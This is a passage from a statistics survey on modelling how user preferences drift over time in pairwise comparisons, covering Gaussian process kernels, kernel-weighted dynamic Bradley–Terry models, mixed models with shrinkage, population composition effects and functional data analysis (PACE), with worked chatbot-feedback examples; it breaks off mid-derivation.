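Rating periods suit monthly chess tournaments better than a user who appears on six scattered days. Long periods make the model ignore changes within each one, while most short periods are empty. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (Ingram, 2019) and *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser, 2019) avoid periods by treating each competitor's skill as a *Gaussian process*, a random curve whose values on any set of dates follow a joint normal distribution. The *kernel* $k(t,t')$ gives the covariance between the values on dates $t$ and $t'$. It takes the dates themselves, so uneven gaps need no special treatment.

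The covariance determines how much an answer on one date affects the estimate for another. In the worked example, the random walk gives a correlation of 0.99 between the preferences on days 70 and 74, and 0.81 between those on days 12 and 70.

A direct calculation with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Maystre and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the process as a filter and smoother that track up to three numbers per competitor, such as the current level and its rate of change. This version is exact for the main kernels they use, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of observations. On a dataset of more than seven million chess games, each pass took just over five seconds with 16 parallel threads.

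### What each kernel assumes

When there are only a few answers, the model's predictions between and after them depend largely on the kernel. In the table below, $d$ is the number of days between $t$ and $t'$, $s^2$ sets the size of the variation, and $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance falls off. For the periodic kernel, $\ell$ instead sets how much a preference varies within the year.

| Kernel | $k(t,t')$ | What it assumes | Prediction during a long silence |
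|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener (random walk) | $q\min(t,t')$ | Wandering without limit | Stays at the last estimate, with ever-growing uncertainty |
| Matérn 1/2 | $s^2 e^{-d/\ell}$ | Jagged movement around a long-run level | Returns to that level, and the uncertainty levels off |
| Matérn 3/2 | $s^2(1+\sqrt{3}d/\ell)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}d/\ell}$ | Smooth movement around a long-run level | Follows the recent direction briefly, then returns |
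| Linear | $s^2\,t\,t'$ | A steady trend | Extends the trend |
| Periodic | $s^2\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi d/365)/\ell^2)$ | A yearly cycle | Repeats the value from a year earlier |

If the user goes silent after day 120, when the estimate is 32%, the central estimate under the random walk is still 32% on day 180. With a Matérn 1/2 kernel, a long-run level of 50% and $\ell = 100$ days, it is 40%. There are no new answers to distinguish these predictions, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how the preference moves.

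The random walk also has no momentum, so once the current preference is known, the direction of past changes doesn't help predict the next one. Ingram objects to this assumption for sport, where one decline might make another more likely. User preferences might also keep moving in one direction, for example if users come to like detail more as they learn a subject, and a smooth kernel could represent that.

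Adding kernels combines their patterns. A constant kernel plus a Matérn kernel describes someone whose preference fluctuates around a personal level, which need not be 50%. A yearly cycle is harder to justify for the user in the example, because four months of answers cannot show that anything repeats every year. Maystre and colleagues note that converting a periodic kernel to a filter is approximate, though the approximation can be made as accurate as needed.

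Multiplying kernels can separate drift from context. Ingram multiplied a kernel over time by a kernel over tennis court surfaces, so that a match on clay last month is stronger evidence of a player's skill on clay today than on grass. The fitted correlations between surfaces ranged from 72% to 81%. The same method could model a user's choices on a phone and at a desk as related but different, if someone recorded the device.

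### Smoothing without a model of motion

A developer may not want to assume any particular kind of path. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, assume only that the probability of each outcome changes gradually. To estimate utilities at time $t$, they weight each comparison by how close in time it is to $t$ and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted results. They use "kernel" in a different sense, for the weighting function, which is often a bell curve. Its width, the *bandwidth* $h$, determines how quickly a comparison's weight falls with its distance in time from $t$. NS-DPO's discounting is a one-sided version of this idea, with weights that fall off exponentially into the past.

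A Bradley–Terry estimate exists only if, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. With only two options, each must have won at least once. Bong and colleagues prove that a unique estimate exists at time $t$ if the weighted data meet this condition. Weighting helps sparse data meet it because a bell curve never reaches zero, so a win on any date counts. An option with no comparisons this month can still get an estimate from comparisons in other months.

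Even when an estimate exists, it can be useless. Suppose a user picks the detailed answer once, then 58 days later picks the concise answer three times. With a bandwidth of 10 days, the earlier choice has a relative weight of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ on the later date. The estimated log-odds in favour of the concise answer are then about 18, which is near certainty from only three answers. A Bayesian filter avoids this because its prior limits how far three answers can move the estimate.

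The error bound of Bong and colleagues applies to $N$ items when every pair meets at least $T$ times. With high probability, the largest error in any item's score at time $t$ is at most

$$48\,M(t)\,\big(\delta_h(t) + C h\big).$$

$M(t)$ is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest item, where an item's strength is the exponential of its utility. $\delta_h(t)$ measures how unevenly the comparisons are spread over pairs, and $C$ is a constant. The theoretical bandwidth balances learning error against tracking error. It is of order $(\log N/NT)^{1/3}$, and so is the error if the comparisons are evenly spread. For fixed utilities, the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data when utilities change over time, compared with about four times when they are fixed.

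The theorem allows irregular timing only if every stretch of time contains roughly its share of the comparisons. A user who is absent for nearly half the period meets this condition only with very loose constants. The theorem also guarantees the bound only with probability at least $1 - 2/N$, minus the chance that no estimate exists. With two options, $N = 2$ and $1 - 2/N$ is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is therefore better suited to a league with many teams or a leaderboard with many AI models than to one person choosing between two styles.

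In practice, Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out each comparison in turn, predicting it from the rest, and keeping the bandwidth with the best average score. For an individual user, this procedure could favour too narrow a bandwidth, because the omitted answer can usually be predicted from others in the same session, which isn't possible when predicting next month's answers. Predicting whole future sessions would be a fairer test.

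Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, give a faster method using the same kind of weights. They turn the weighted results into a random walk between items that moves towards winners, and score each item by the share of time the walk spends there. They also prove that the estimation errors become approximately normal as the data grow, which gives confidence intervals. For example, they estimate that the Golden State Warriors had a 51% chance of beating the Houston Rockets at the end of the 2017–18 basketball season, with a 95% interval of 46% to 57%. These intervals leave out the error from smoothing over scores that change with time, and the theory again requires many items and many comparisons.

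### Gains on real data

Most of the evidence comes from sport. Maystre and colleagues compared their model with a static one and with TrueSkill, a rating system based on a random walk. The table gives each model's log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and assigning equal probabilities gives 0.693 for two possible results and 1.099 for three.

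| Data | Static | TrueSkill | Gaussian process | Kernel chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.552 | Linear trend plus random walk |
| Basketball | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.630 | Constant plus Matérn 1/2 |
| Football | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.926 | Constant plus Matérn 1/2 |
| Chess, 1950–1980 | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.026 | Constant plus random walk |

In basketball, where the data cover more than 70 years, the static model predicts the winner 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the Gaussian process reaches 64.5%. Most of the gain comes from letting skill change at all, since TrueSkill, which also does this, reaches 64.4%. In football and chess, modelling change adds very little. Adding home advantage to the football model lowered the loss from 0.926 to 0.900, far more than modelling drift did. A developer might likewise learn more from recording what a user was doing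 than from a better model of drift.

Other comparisons show a similar pattern:

- Ingram tested 2,623 tennis matches from 2018. The Gaussian process had a slightly lower log loss than Glicko (0.634 against 0.637 with the same starting date), and including court surfaces lowered it to 0.631. But Elo, with data going back to 2002, picked the most winners, 64.4% against 63.7% for the best Gaussian process.
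- Tian and colleagues predicted three basketball seasons. Their method was right 63.8% of the time with a bandwidth of one season, compared with 59.3% for its static version and 63.6% for Elo. Its lead over Elo is about ten games out of 3,690, and it trailed Elo at the other three bandwidths they tried.
- In simulations with 50 teams, Bong and colleagues cut the average error in a team's rank from 3.75 places to 2.29, compared with fitting each date separately. The two methods were equally good at predicting individual results.

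Coulom provides a more direct comparison with discounting. Whole-History Rating, a method based on the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, fits every player's entire history at once. It predicted results better than Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and methods that give old games less weight.

Maystre and colleagues suggest that their model also applies to human preferences and opinions, but sports data are much richer than most users' feedback. The basketball teams in their data average over 1,300 games each, and the tennis players about 62 matches. They also predicted each game from all results up to the day before, so their tests give little evidence of how well the models predict after long gaps between observations.

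### Can one person's answers reveal the speed of drift?

The worked example assumed that $q = 0.01$. The main objection to these models is that one person's few answers cannot show both how fast the preference moves and how noisy the answers are. If a user's choices vary from session to session, the preference may be moving quickly, or it may be stable while the user's mood or level of care varies.

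In principle, we can distinguish drift from noise by comparing sessions separated by different gaps, because a random walk makes answers differ more as the gap grows, while noise has the same effect at any gap. But with four answers per session, the randomness of individual choices alone gives the difference in log-odds between two sessions a variance of about 2, and 58 days of drift at $q = 0.01$ add only 0.58. Six sessions are far too few to detect such a small increase reliably.

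The 24 answers confirm this. With the same starting assumptions as before, they are about 2.6 times as probable under $q = 0.01$ as under no drift, which is weak evidence of drift. They are almost equally probable under $q = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$, although the second speed is five times the first. Yet the estimated concise share on day 120 is 50% with no drift, 32% at $q = 0.01$ and 24% at $q = 0.05$.

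Glickman also found the unknown speed difficult to handle. One solution in the thesis is to run the analysis for several candidate speeds and weight the results by how well each speed fits the data. For this user, that would give a wider range that better reflects the uncertainty, but it wouldn't determine the speed.

It is better to estimate the speed of change from many people's data together. Maystre and colleagues fit one set of kernel parameters for a whole sport, choosing the values that make all the results most probable. The fitted timescale of change was 1.75 years for basketball teams and 7.5 years for tennis players, an estimate that no single player's record could support. The same approach could work for users. If each user's answers are on average 5% more probable under one speed than another, the combined evidence from 200 users favours that speed by about 17,000 to one. Each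 user still has their own path, and the model shares only the typical speed (sharing the shapes of whole curves is a further step).

A shared speed can still be wrong for every individual. If most users never change and a few change abruptly, the fitted speed lies in between, so the estimates move too readily for the stable users and too slowly for the others. The worked example shows this lag, as the filter still put the concise share at 47% on day 70, although the user had chosen the concise answer only once in four. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, points out that a fixed drift variance doesn't allow for sudden changes, and lets the variance change over time. This makes the model more flexible, but more has to be estimated from the same data.

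These models also usually assume that each person's preferences change independently of everyone else's. If a chatbot's answers suddenly become longer and hundreds of users start to prefer brevity in the same week, a model with independent random walks treats this shared shift as hundreds of unrelated changes. A user who gave no feedback that week would keep their old estimate, even though it is probably out of date given the feedback from everyone else.

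## Separating personal change from a population trend with mixed models

Mixed models use everyone's answers to jointly estimate the shared trend and each person's departure from it. A shift among many users therefore also changes the estimate for someone who gave no feedback at the time.

The argument for using a mixed model is that most people give too little feedback to be modeled separately. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that 90,000 Chatbot Arena users cast 240,000 votes in a January 2024 dataset, fewer than three each on average. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) instead fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user, which requires many comparisons from each one.

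Suppose 500 users each make two comparisons in January and two in June. The standard error of any one user's change in log-odds is at least 2, which is too large to be useful. The standard error of the average change across all 500 is about 0.1. We can therefore measure the population's trend well, even though we can't measure any one user's trajectory.

### From lung function to comparisons

Laird and Ware (1982), in *Random-Effects Models for Longitudinal Data*, set out the general model for medical studies, where patients come at different times and miss visits. If $y_i$ is the list of person $i$'s measurements, then

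$$y_i = X_i\beta + Z_i b_i + e_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, D), \qquad e_i \sim N(0, R_i).$$

The *fixed effects* $\beta$ are the same for everyone and describe the population. The *random effects* $b_i$ describe how person $i$ differs from the population, and the matrix $D$ describes how much these effects vary between people. $X_i$ and $Z_i$ contain known quantities such as dates. The errors $e_i$ cover everything else, and $R_i$ allows errors on nearby dates to be correlated.

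In one of Laird and Ware's examples, researchers measured how much air about 200 schoolchildren could breathe out in one second on a normal day, during an air pollution alert, and in the three weeks after it. Average lung function fell during and after the alert. Laird and Ware gave each child one random effect for their usual level and another for their change from the alert onwards. They used the second to pick out the 20 children with the greatest declines, many of whom had developed a cold. Finding out why these children had declined most took information from outside the model.

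For choices between a concise and a detailed answer, the same structure goes inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{concise}) = \sigma(\theta_i(t)), \qquad \theta_i(t) = \underbrace{\beta_0 + \beta_1 t}_{\text{population}} + \underbrace{b_{0i} + b_{1i}t}_{\text{person}} + s_i(t).$$

The *personal intercept* $b_{0i}$ is how much more person $i$ liked concise answers at time 0 than the average person did. The *personal slope* $b_{1i}$ is how much faster or slower than average their preference moves. The last term, $s_i(t)$, replaces the correlated errors and covers temporary states, such as a hurried afternoon, that make answers given close together more alike than the rest of the model predicts. An analyst who leaves it out treats five answers from one hurried afternoon as five independent pieces of evidence. *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (2001) shows that standard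 software for yes-or-no data can fit mixed models to comparisons.

A mixed model can change a conclusion about which AI model people prefer even if it ignores dates. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 20 pairs of stories by different models. When the researchers resampled the story pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of the resamples. The result was no longer statistically significant once a logistic mixed model also allowed for differences between annotators, which matter because 20 votes from one person with a strong taste are weak evidence of what other people would choose.

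### Uneven data and the assumptions behind the fit

The model does not require people to answer equally often or on the same dates. Each answer adds one term to the likelihood and enters with its own date, as in a Gaussian process. Chen and Zhang (2019) warn in *A Latent Gaussian Process Model for Analyzing Intensive Longitudinal Data* that forcing irregularly spaced data into regular periods is likely to introduce bias, because it ignores differences in the time between observations.

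The software first chooses the fixed effects and variances that make everyone's answers most probable, averaging over each person's possible departures. It then uses each person's answers to estimate their departure, with the fitted population as a prior. Laird and Ware note that the usual standard errors are too small because they treat the estimated variances as exact. This matters most when there are few people.

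The standard model assumes that people's departures from the population trend are normally distributed and unrelated to when they give feedback. The second assumption may be false.

Estimating the variance between people requires repeated answers from the same people. Suppose 1,000 people make one comparison each and 700 choose the concise answer. Everyone may have a 70% chance of choosing it, or 700 people may always choose it and 300 never. Both cases produce the same data. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), choices alone cannot identify the average preference of a mixed, anonymous pool, but adding response times can make this possible under a specific model of how people decide.

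The average preference can even favour the option that loses the majority vote. If 80% of users slightly prefer concise answers ($\theta = 0.5$) and 20% strongly prefer detailed ones ($\theta = -3$), concise answers win 50.7% of the votes, but the average of $\theta$ is $-0.2$, which favours detail. Aiyer and Shao prove that recovering the correct ranking by average utility requires repeated comparisons from the same person on the same task. The number needed grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' average utilities. Their result holds without any assumption about how users' preferences relate to each other. A mixed model can work with fewer repeats because it assumes a distribution of preferences, but its estimate depends on that assumption.

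### How far an estimate shrinks

For a model with only a personal intercept, the share of a person's apparent distance from the population average that survives in the estimate is approximately

$$w = \frac{n\,p(1-p)}{n\,p(1-p) + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ the probability of choosing the concise answer and $\tau^2$ the variance of log-odds between people. The numerator is the information in the person's own answers, and $1/\tau^2$ is the information from knowing that they belong to the population. With $\tau^2 = 1$ and evenly matched options, this simplifies to $n/(n+4)$.

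| Comparisons | Distance kept, evenly matched options | Distance kept, 90:10 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 31% |
| 24 | 86% | 68% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% |

The right-hand column is lower because lopsided choices carry less information. The variance between people, $\tau^2$, also matters. With five evenly matched comparisons, a person's estimate keeps 24% of the distance if $\tau^2 = 0.25$ and 83% if $\tau^2 = 4$, because an unusual set of five answers is more likely to be a fluke when people are very alike.

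Shrinkage lowers the average error across the population, but it doesn't help everyone. With five comparisons and $\tau^2 = 1$, it increases the expected squared error for people more than about 1.7 units from the average, who make up about 9% of the population if the normal assumption holds.

These people have minority preferences. Suppose the average user chooses the concise answer 73% of the time ($\theta = 1$), and one user chooses it 27% of the time ($\theta = -1$). After five comparisons, the expected estimate for that user is about $-0.1$, which makes someone who clearly prefers detail look nearly indifferent. After 24 comparisons, the estimate is about $-0.7$, which corresponds to choosing the concise answer 33% of the time.

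The model shrinks real personal changes even more, because change is harder to measure than level. The estimated preference of the user with 24 answers over four months moved by $-2.2$ between the early and late sessions, with a standard error of 0.94. If personal changes over such a period have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model keeps only $0.25/(0.25 + 0.89) = 22\%$ of the apparent change and estimates a move of about $-0.5$. Keeping half of it would take at least 64 comparisons, 32 early and 32 late.

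If other users moved by $-0.5$ on average, the estimate for this user becomes about $-0.9$. The mixed model gives a user with no late feedback the average change of $-0.5$, which will be wrong if that user didn't follow the trend.

### Three ways to protect unusual users

The first is to shrink people towards a group that resembles them. Laird and Ware let the personal effects depend on characteristics such as sex or place of residence, and a developer could use occupation or language in the same way. If lawyers tend to prefer detail, a new lawyer's estimate starts from the lawyers' average. When the relevant groups aren't known in advance, Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, split people by the characteristics along which their preferences differ. But a lawyer who likes brevity is now a minority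 within the group, and shrinkage pulls their estimate towards other lawyers. Group differences can also be illusory. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) used a mixed model to study how people labelled sexist posts, and found no significant effect of gender after allowing for variation between annotators and between texts.

A mixture model instead assumes several types of people and infers each person's type from their answers. *A mixture model for longitudinal partially ranked data* (Francis, Dittrich and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach on three rounds of a British survey about people's political priorities, after converting rankings into comparisons. Suppose that 90% of users choose concise answers 80% of the time, and the other 10% choose them 20% of the time. A new user picks the detailed answer four times out of five. Those choices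 are 64 times as probable for the smaller group, so the user has an 88% chance of belonging to it, and the model predicts that they will choose concise answers 27% of the time. A normal model with the same mean and variance predicts about 51%. But if the user is actually indifferent, neither type in the mixture describes them.

The remaining option is a distribution with heavier tails, which gives extreme people a higher probability. *Flexible Bayesian Modeling for Longitudinal Binary and Ordinal Responses* (Kang and Kottas, 2024) uses a Student-$t$ process for this purpose. If a person's estimate has a standard error of 0.7 and the population variance is 1, a normal distribution shrinks the estimate to roughly 67% of its original distance from the average, whatever that distance is. A $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom shrinks it to about 75% for someone three units away and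 about 34% for someone half a unit away.

A distribution with heavier tails than the normal may suit personal slopes particularly well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found that 18 of 2,571 crowd workers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the two halves of an image-labelling session. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), experienced workers' accuracy changed by only about three points on average over their whole time on a task. Both papers measured accuracy rather than preferences, but if preferences change similarly, with most people steady and a few changing a lot, a normal distribution of slopes will understate the large changes.

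### When the population drifts and nobody changes

Suppose one group of users always has an 80% chance of choosing the concise answer and another a 20% chance, and the first group's share of the feedback rises from 50% in January to 80% in June. The pooled rate of choosing the concise answer then rises from 50% to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$, and a reward model that included the date but not the person would learn a strong trend towards brevity.

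Following the same people shows what happened. Suppose 100 people respond on each date, but 30 of the January respondents leave and 30 new ones join.

| Respondents | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 68% |
| 70 who answered both times | 63% | 63% |
| 30 who left | 20% | |
| 30 who joined | | 80% |

The *within-person* change is zero, and the whole increase comes from *between-person* differences. If we had only one answer per person and no other information about them, we couldn't tell this apart from a real shift.

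Adding a personal intercept doesn't completely solve the problem. When each person gives only two or three answers, the intercepts shrink towards the average, and part of the difference between early and late respondents leaks into the time trend. A better model includes each person's average feedback date, $\bar t_i$, as a separate variable:

$$\theta_i(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_W (t - \bar t_i) + \beta_B\, \bar t_i + b_{0i}.$$

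Here $\beta_W$ measures how people change over time, and $\beta_B$ measures how people who answer later differ from those who answer earlier. In the example, $\beta_W$ is zero and $\beta_B$ is positive.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI-written notes that correct posts on the social network X, used a model with rater intercepts. It found that human-written notes received less positive ratings as they aged, and that the decline was less steep for AI-written notes. But the 10,345 raters each contributed ratings for about two pairs of notes, so some of the pattern could come from differences between early and late raters rather than from changes in individual raters.

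Pools of annotators can differ greatly. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared labels from crowd workers and experts on the same pairs of AI answers. In the 2,885 cases where each pool was unanimous, they gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A developer who replaced crowd workers with experts between two rounds of training could therefore reverse about one in eleven such labels without anyone changing their mind. Jha recommends keeping each annotator's labels separate, which is not done in some public datasets.

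Sociologists use repeated interviews to study whether public opinion shifts because people update their views. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models on 183 survey items. In the first, people keep their changes, so their latest answer predicts the next one better than an older answer does. In the second, people vary around a settled view, so old and recent answers predict the next one equally well. The second model corresponds to a personal intercept without a slope. Research with short panels has mostly favoured settled views, but *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to evidence from longer panels that people change after major life events. A few months of feedback may likewise be too short to show lasting change.

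Even when a study follows the same people, their ratings can shift because the things they judge have changed. Users may rate a chatbot lower in June because they expect more or because its answers got worse. To separate these effects, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, alongside AI-generated ideas. Between the two rounds, they tuned the system to the first ratings. The apparent improvement in the AI ideas disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. But that change averaged only 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from $-0.12$ to 1.01, so the correction is uncertain. Individual ratings were so noisy that only a shift of more than 4.4 points would have been convincing for any one person.

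### A month with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used Laird and Ware's linear model to study how people's responses to AI change. They randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. The model gave each participant their own intercept and slope.

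In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, while helpfulness ratings stayed stable. A change in who was giving ratings is unlikely to explain these trends, because 91% of participants who began the conversations stayed to the end and dropout did not differ between versions. AI training usually relies on first impressions, which here would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth. However, each participant used only one version, so the study compares trends between groups and doesn't show that anyone's preference between versions reversed.

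Kirk and colleagues also used the personal slopes to sort participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and whether they became more or less sad when the week's conversations ended. They classified 23% as liking it less while becoming sadder to stop, a possible sign of dependency. This figure is hard to interpret because shrinkage may well have inflated the share of participants with a rising sadness slope. Participants rated their sadness only once a week, and the average slope was positive. A participant whose four ratings showed no clear trend would get an estimated slope close to that average and be counted as becoming sadder.

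### Straight lines over long gaps

The slopes in this study describe only 20 sessions, and extending them much further gives implausible results. The gap in engagement ratings between warm and cold versions closed by about 0.36 points per session. If that continued for another year of weekday sessions, people would rate the cold versions about 90 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. A straight line can also hide when changes happened within the month. Sadness at stopping rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

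Sparse feedback makes the problem worse because the line has to cover long periods without data. For the user with 24 answers, a line through the early and late averages predicts a 0.03% chance of choosing the concise answer on day 365. Keeping only 22% of the slope raises this to about 15%, which is less absurd but still assumes, without evidence, that the preference moves in one direction for eight months.

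Uncertainty also grows faster than under a random walk. If personal slopes have a standard deviation of 0.01 per day, they add a spread of 1 unit after 100 days and 3.7 after a year. A random walk with the same spread at 100 days reaches only 1.9 after a year. A straight line can't describe someone who changes their mind once and keeps the new view, or someone who later changes back. A late answer tilts the whole line, so it also changes the estimate for the first day.

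Chen and Zhang find that simple shapes such as lines are adequate when each person has fewer than about ten measurements, but too rigid for longer records. They model each person's deviation from the population's average curve as a Gaussian process, which allows the deviation to bend over time. But when each user has given only a handful of answers, most of the information about how a user's curve bends has to come from other people.

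## Borrowing the shape of change from other people with functional data analysis

Functional data analysis is a branch of statistics that treats each person's data as a curve. A user's preference has some value at every moment, and each piece of feedback is a noisy measurement of it. Five measurements are too few to show how one user's curve bends, but pooling five from each of 2,000 users, taken on different dates, can show which shapes are common. If users who start out keen on detailed answers usually lose interest in the second month, then a user's early liking for detail is evidence that it will later fade.

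Functional data analysis estimates the form of the change from everyone's data. Mixed models also borrow from the population, but the analyst decides in advance what form a trend can take, usually a straight line. With a Gaussian process, the analyst chooses the kernel.

### How PACE works

Yao, Müller and Wang (2005), in *Functional Data Analysis for Sparse Longitudinal Data*, introduced a widely used method for sparse and irregular data. They call it PACE, for principal components analysis through conditional expectation. It models person $i$'s reading on date $T_{ij}$ as

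$$Y_{ij} = \mu(T_{ij}) + \sum_k \xi_{ik}\,\phi_k(T_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the population's average curve, and each $\phi_k$ is a *mode of variation*, a typical way people's curves differ from the average. The *score* $\xi_{ik}$ is the amount of mode $k$ in person $i$'s curve, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The method has five steps.

1. **Average curve.** Pool everyone's readings and smooth them over time to get $\hat\mu(t)$.
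2. **Covariance surface.** For each pair of readings from the same person, multiply their deviations from the average curve. A person with two readings supplies one product, and a person with six supplies 15. If people who are above average in January tend to be above average in June, the products for that pair of months are mostly positive. Smoothing all the products gives a surface $\hat G(s,t)$, the estimated covariance between any two dates.
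3. **Noise variance.** The second step leaves out the product of a reading with itself, because the reading's own noise inflates it. Smoothing these squares separately gives an estimate of $G(t,t) + \sigma^2$. Subtracting the surface's value at $(t,t)$ leaves the noise variance, which PACE averages over the middle half of the period.
4. **Modes.** Break the surface into a sum of simple pieces, $\hat G(s,t) = \sum_k \hat\lambda_k\hat\phi_k(s)\hat\phi_k(t)$, where $\hat\lambda_k$ is the variance of people's scores on mode $k$. This is *functional principal component analysis*. A few modes usually account for most of the variation, and PACE drops the rest.
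5. **Scores.** Estimate each person's scores from their own readings, using the population's modes.

With plenty of readings, an analyst could compute a score by averaging a person's deviations over the whole curve, weighted by the mode. This fails with two readings, so PACE uses the expected score given the readings that exist:

$$\hat\xi_{ik} = \hat\lambda_k\,\hat\phi_{ik}^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_i).$$

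$Y_i$ is the list of person $i$'s readings, and $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\phi_{ik}$ are the average curve and mode $k$ on the same dates. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the readings, with entries taken from the surface and $\hat\sigma^2$ added on the diagonal. Its inverse gives less weight to noisy readings and to readings that largely repeat each other. The formula also shrinks the scores of people with little data towards zero.

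The person's estimated curve is then $\hat\mu(t) + \sum_k \hat\xi_{ik}\hat\phi_k(t)$. An analyst can choose the number of modes by leaving out each person in turn and checking how well the rest of the data predict that person's readings.

### One early reading

Suppose the average curve is zero throughout, the noise variance is 1, and there is a single mode with variance 1 that runs in a straight line from −1 at the start to +1 at the end. People in this population differ only in which way they cross over. (PACE scales its modes differently, but the predicted curves are the same.)

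A new user gives one reading of +1 at the start. The covariance matrix is a single number, $1 \times (-1)^2 + 1 = 2$, so the score is

$$\hat\xi = 1 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - 0) = -0.5.$$

The estimated curve is $-0.5\,\phi(t)$, which starts at +0.5 and ends at −0.5. If the values are log-odds of preferring concise answers, the model predicts that the probability will fall from 62% to 38%, although the user has given no sign of changing.

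This works well if the user follows the population pattern. Across the population, one early reading halves the expected squared error at the end, from 1 to 0.5. But if the user's preference stays at +1, the prediction of −0.5 is off by 1.5, while the population average would be off by 1. A second reading of +1, at the end, brings the score to zero. The model has no mode for people who are steadily above average, so it treats both readings as noise.

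Real populations usually include people whose values stay high or low over time. The table adds a flat second mode to represent these differences in level and shows the resulting prediction from the same early reading.

| Variance of the level | Predicted value at the start | Predicted value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

An early reading can therefore predict a reversal, nothing at all or continued preference, depending on what other people's curves look like.

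The modes also determine the estimates in gaps between answers. For the user with 24 answers, the random walk put the chance of a concise choice on day 40, in the middle of the 58-day gap, at 49%. Suppose most of the variation between other users comes from switches between days 30 and 40. With a mode of that shape and variance 1, the estimate for this user is 71% until day 30 and 29% from day 40. The user's answers determine the size and direction of the change, but its timing comes from other people. If this user changed their mind on day 13, the estimate is wrong for more than two weeks, and the user's own answers would not reveal the mistake.

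### Tests with known curves

Yao and colleagues simulated 100 people with one to four readings each. PACE recovered their curves with an average squared error, summed over the whole period, of 1.33, compared with 2.32 when scores were computed by the older averaging method. Predicting the average curve for everyone would have given an error of about 5, so PACE recovered nearly three quarters of the variation between people.

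The simulated readings were much more informative than comparisons, because the variance between people was on average twice the readings' noise variance. A single comparison has a noise variance of at least 4 on the log-odds scale. If the variance between people is 1 on that scale, it takes about eight comparisons to match one reading.

They also tested PACE on the activity of 92 yeast genes, each measured 18 times. They kept only one to six readings per gene and reconstructed the curves from those. The results were similar to those from the complete data, and for four randomly chosen genes, the complete-data curves lay inside the 95% bands. However, the experimenters had chemically synchronised the yeast cells, so the genes followed a shared timeline. Chatbot users have no shared timeline unless their changes depend on something they have in common, such as a product update or the time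 since they signed up.

An application to 283 men with HIV resembles user feedback more closely. Each man had between 1 and 14 measurements of his immune cells, with a median of six, because many missed visits. The main mode, which accounted for 77% of the variation, was mostly a difference in overall level. The next two contrasted early with later periods and accounted for 12% and 8%. Very early and very late measurements were weakly correlated, while measurements from the middle onwards stayed strongly correlated. Yao and colleagues point out that a mixed model with straight lines would not have produced this pattern.

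### Hidden curves for yes-or-no answers

PACE requires numerical measurements, but a comparison produces only a choice. Hall, Müller and Yao (2008), in *Modelling sparse generalized longitudinal observations with latent Gaussian processes*, assume that each person has a hidden real-valued curve $X_i(t)$ and that the probability of a "yes" at time $t$ is $\sigma(X_i(t))$. If the choice is always between a concise and a detailed answer, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $X_i(t)$ as the preference trajectory $\theta_i(t)$.

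Nobody observes the hidden curve, so they estimate its average and covariance from the choices. First, they smooth the zeros and ones over time to get the share of "yes" answers, $\hat\alpha(t)$, and convert it to log-odds, $\hat\mu(t)$. Next, they smooth the products of each person's answers on different dates to get $\hat\beta(s,t)$, the estimated probability of answering "yes" on both dates. The covariance of the hidden curve is then approximately

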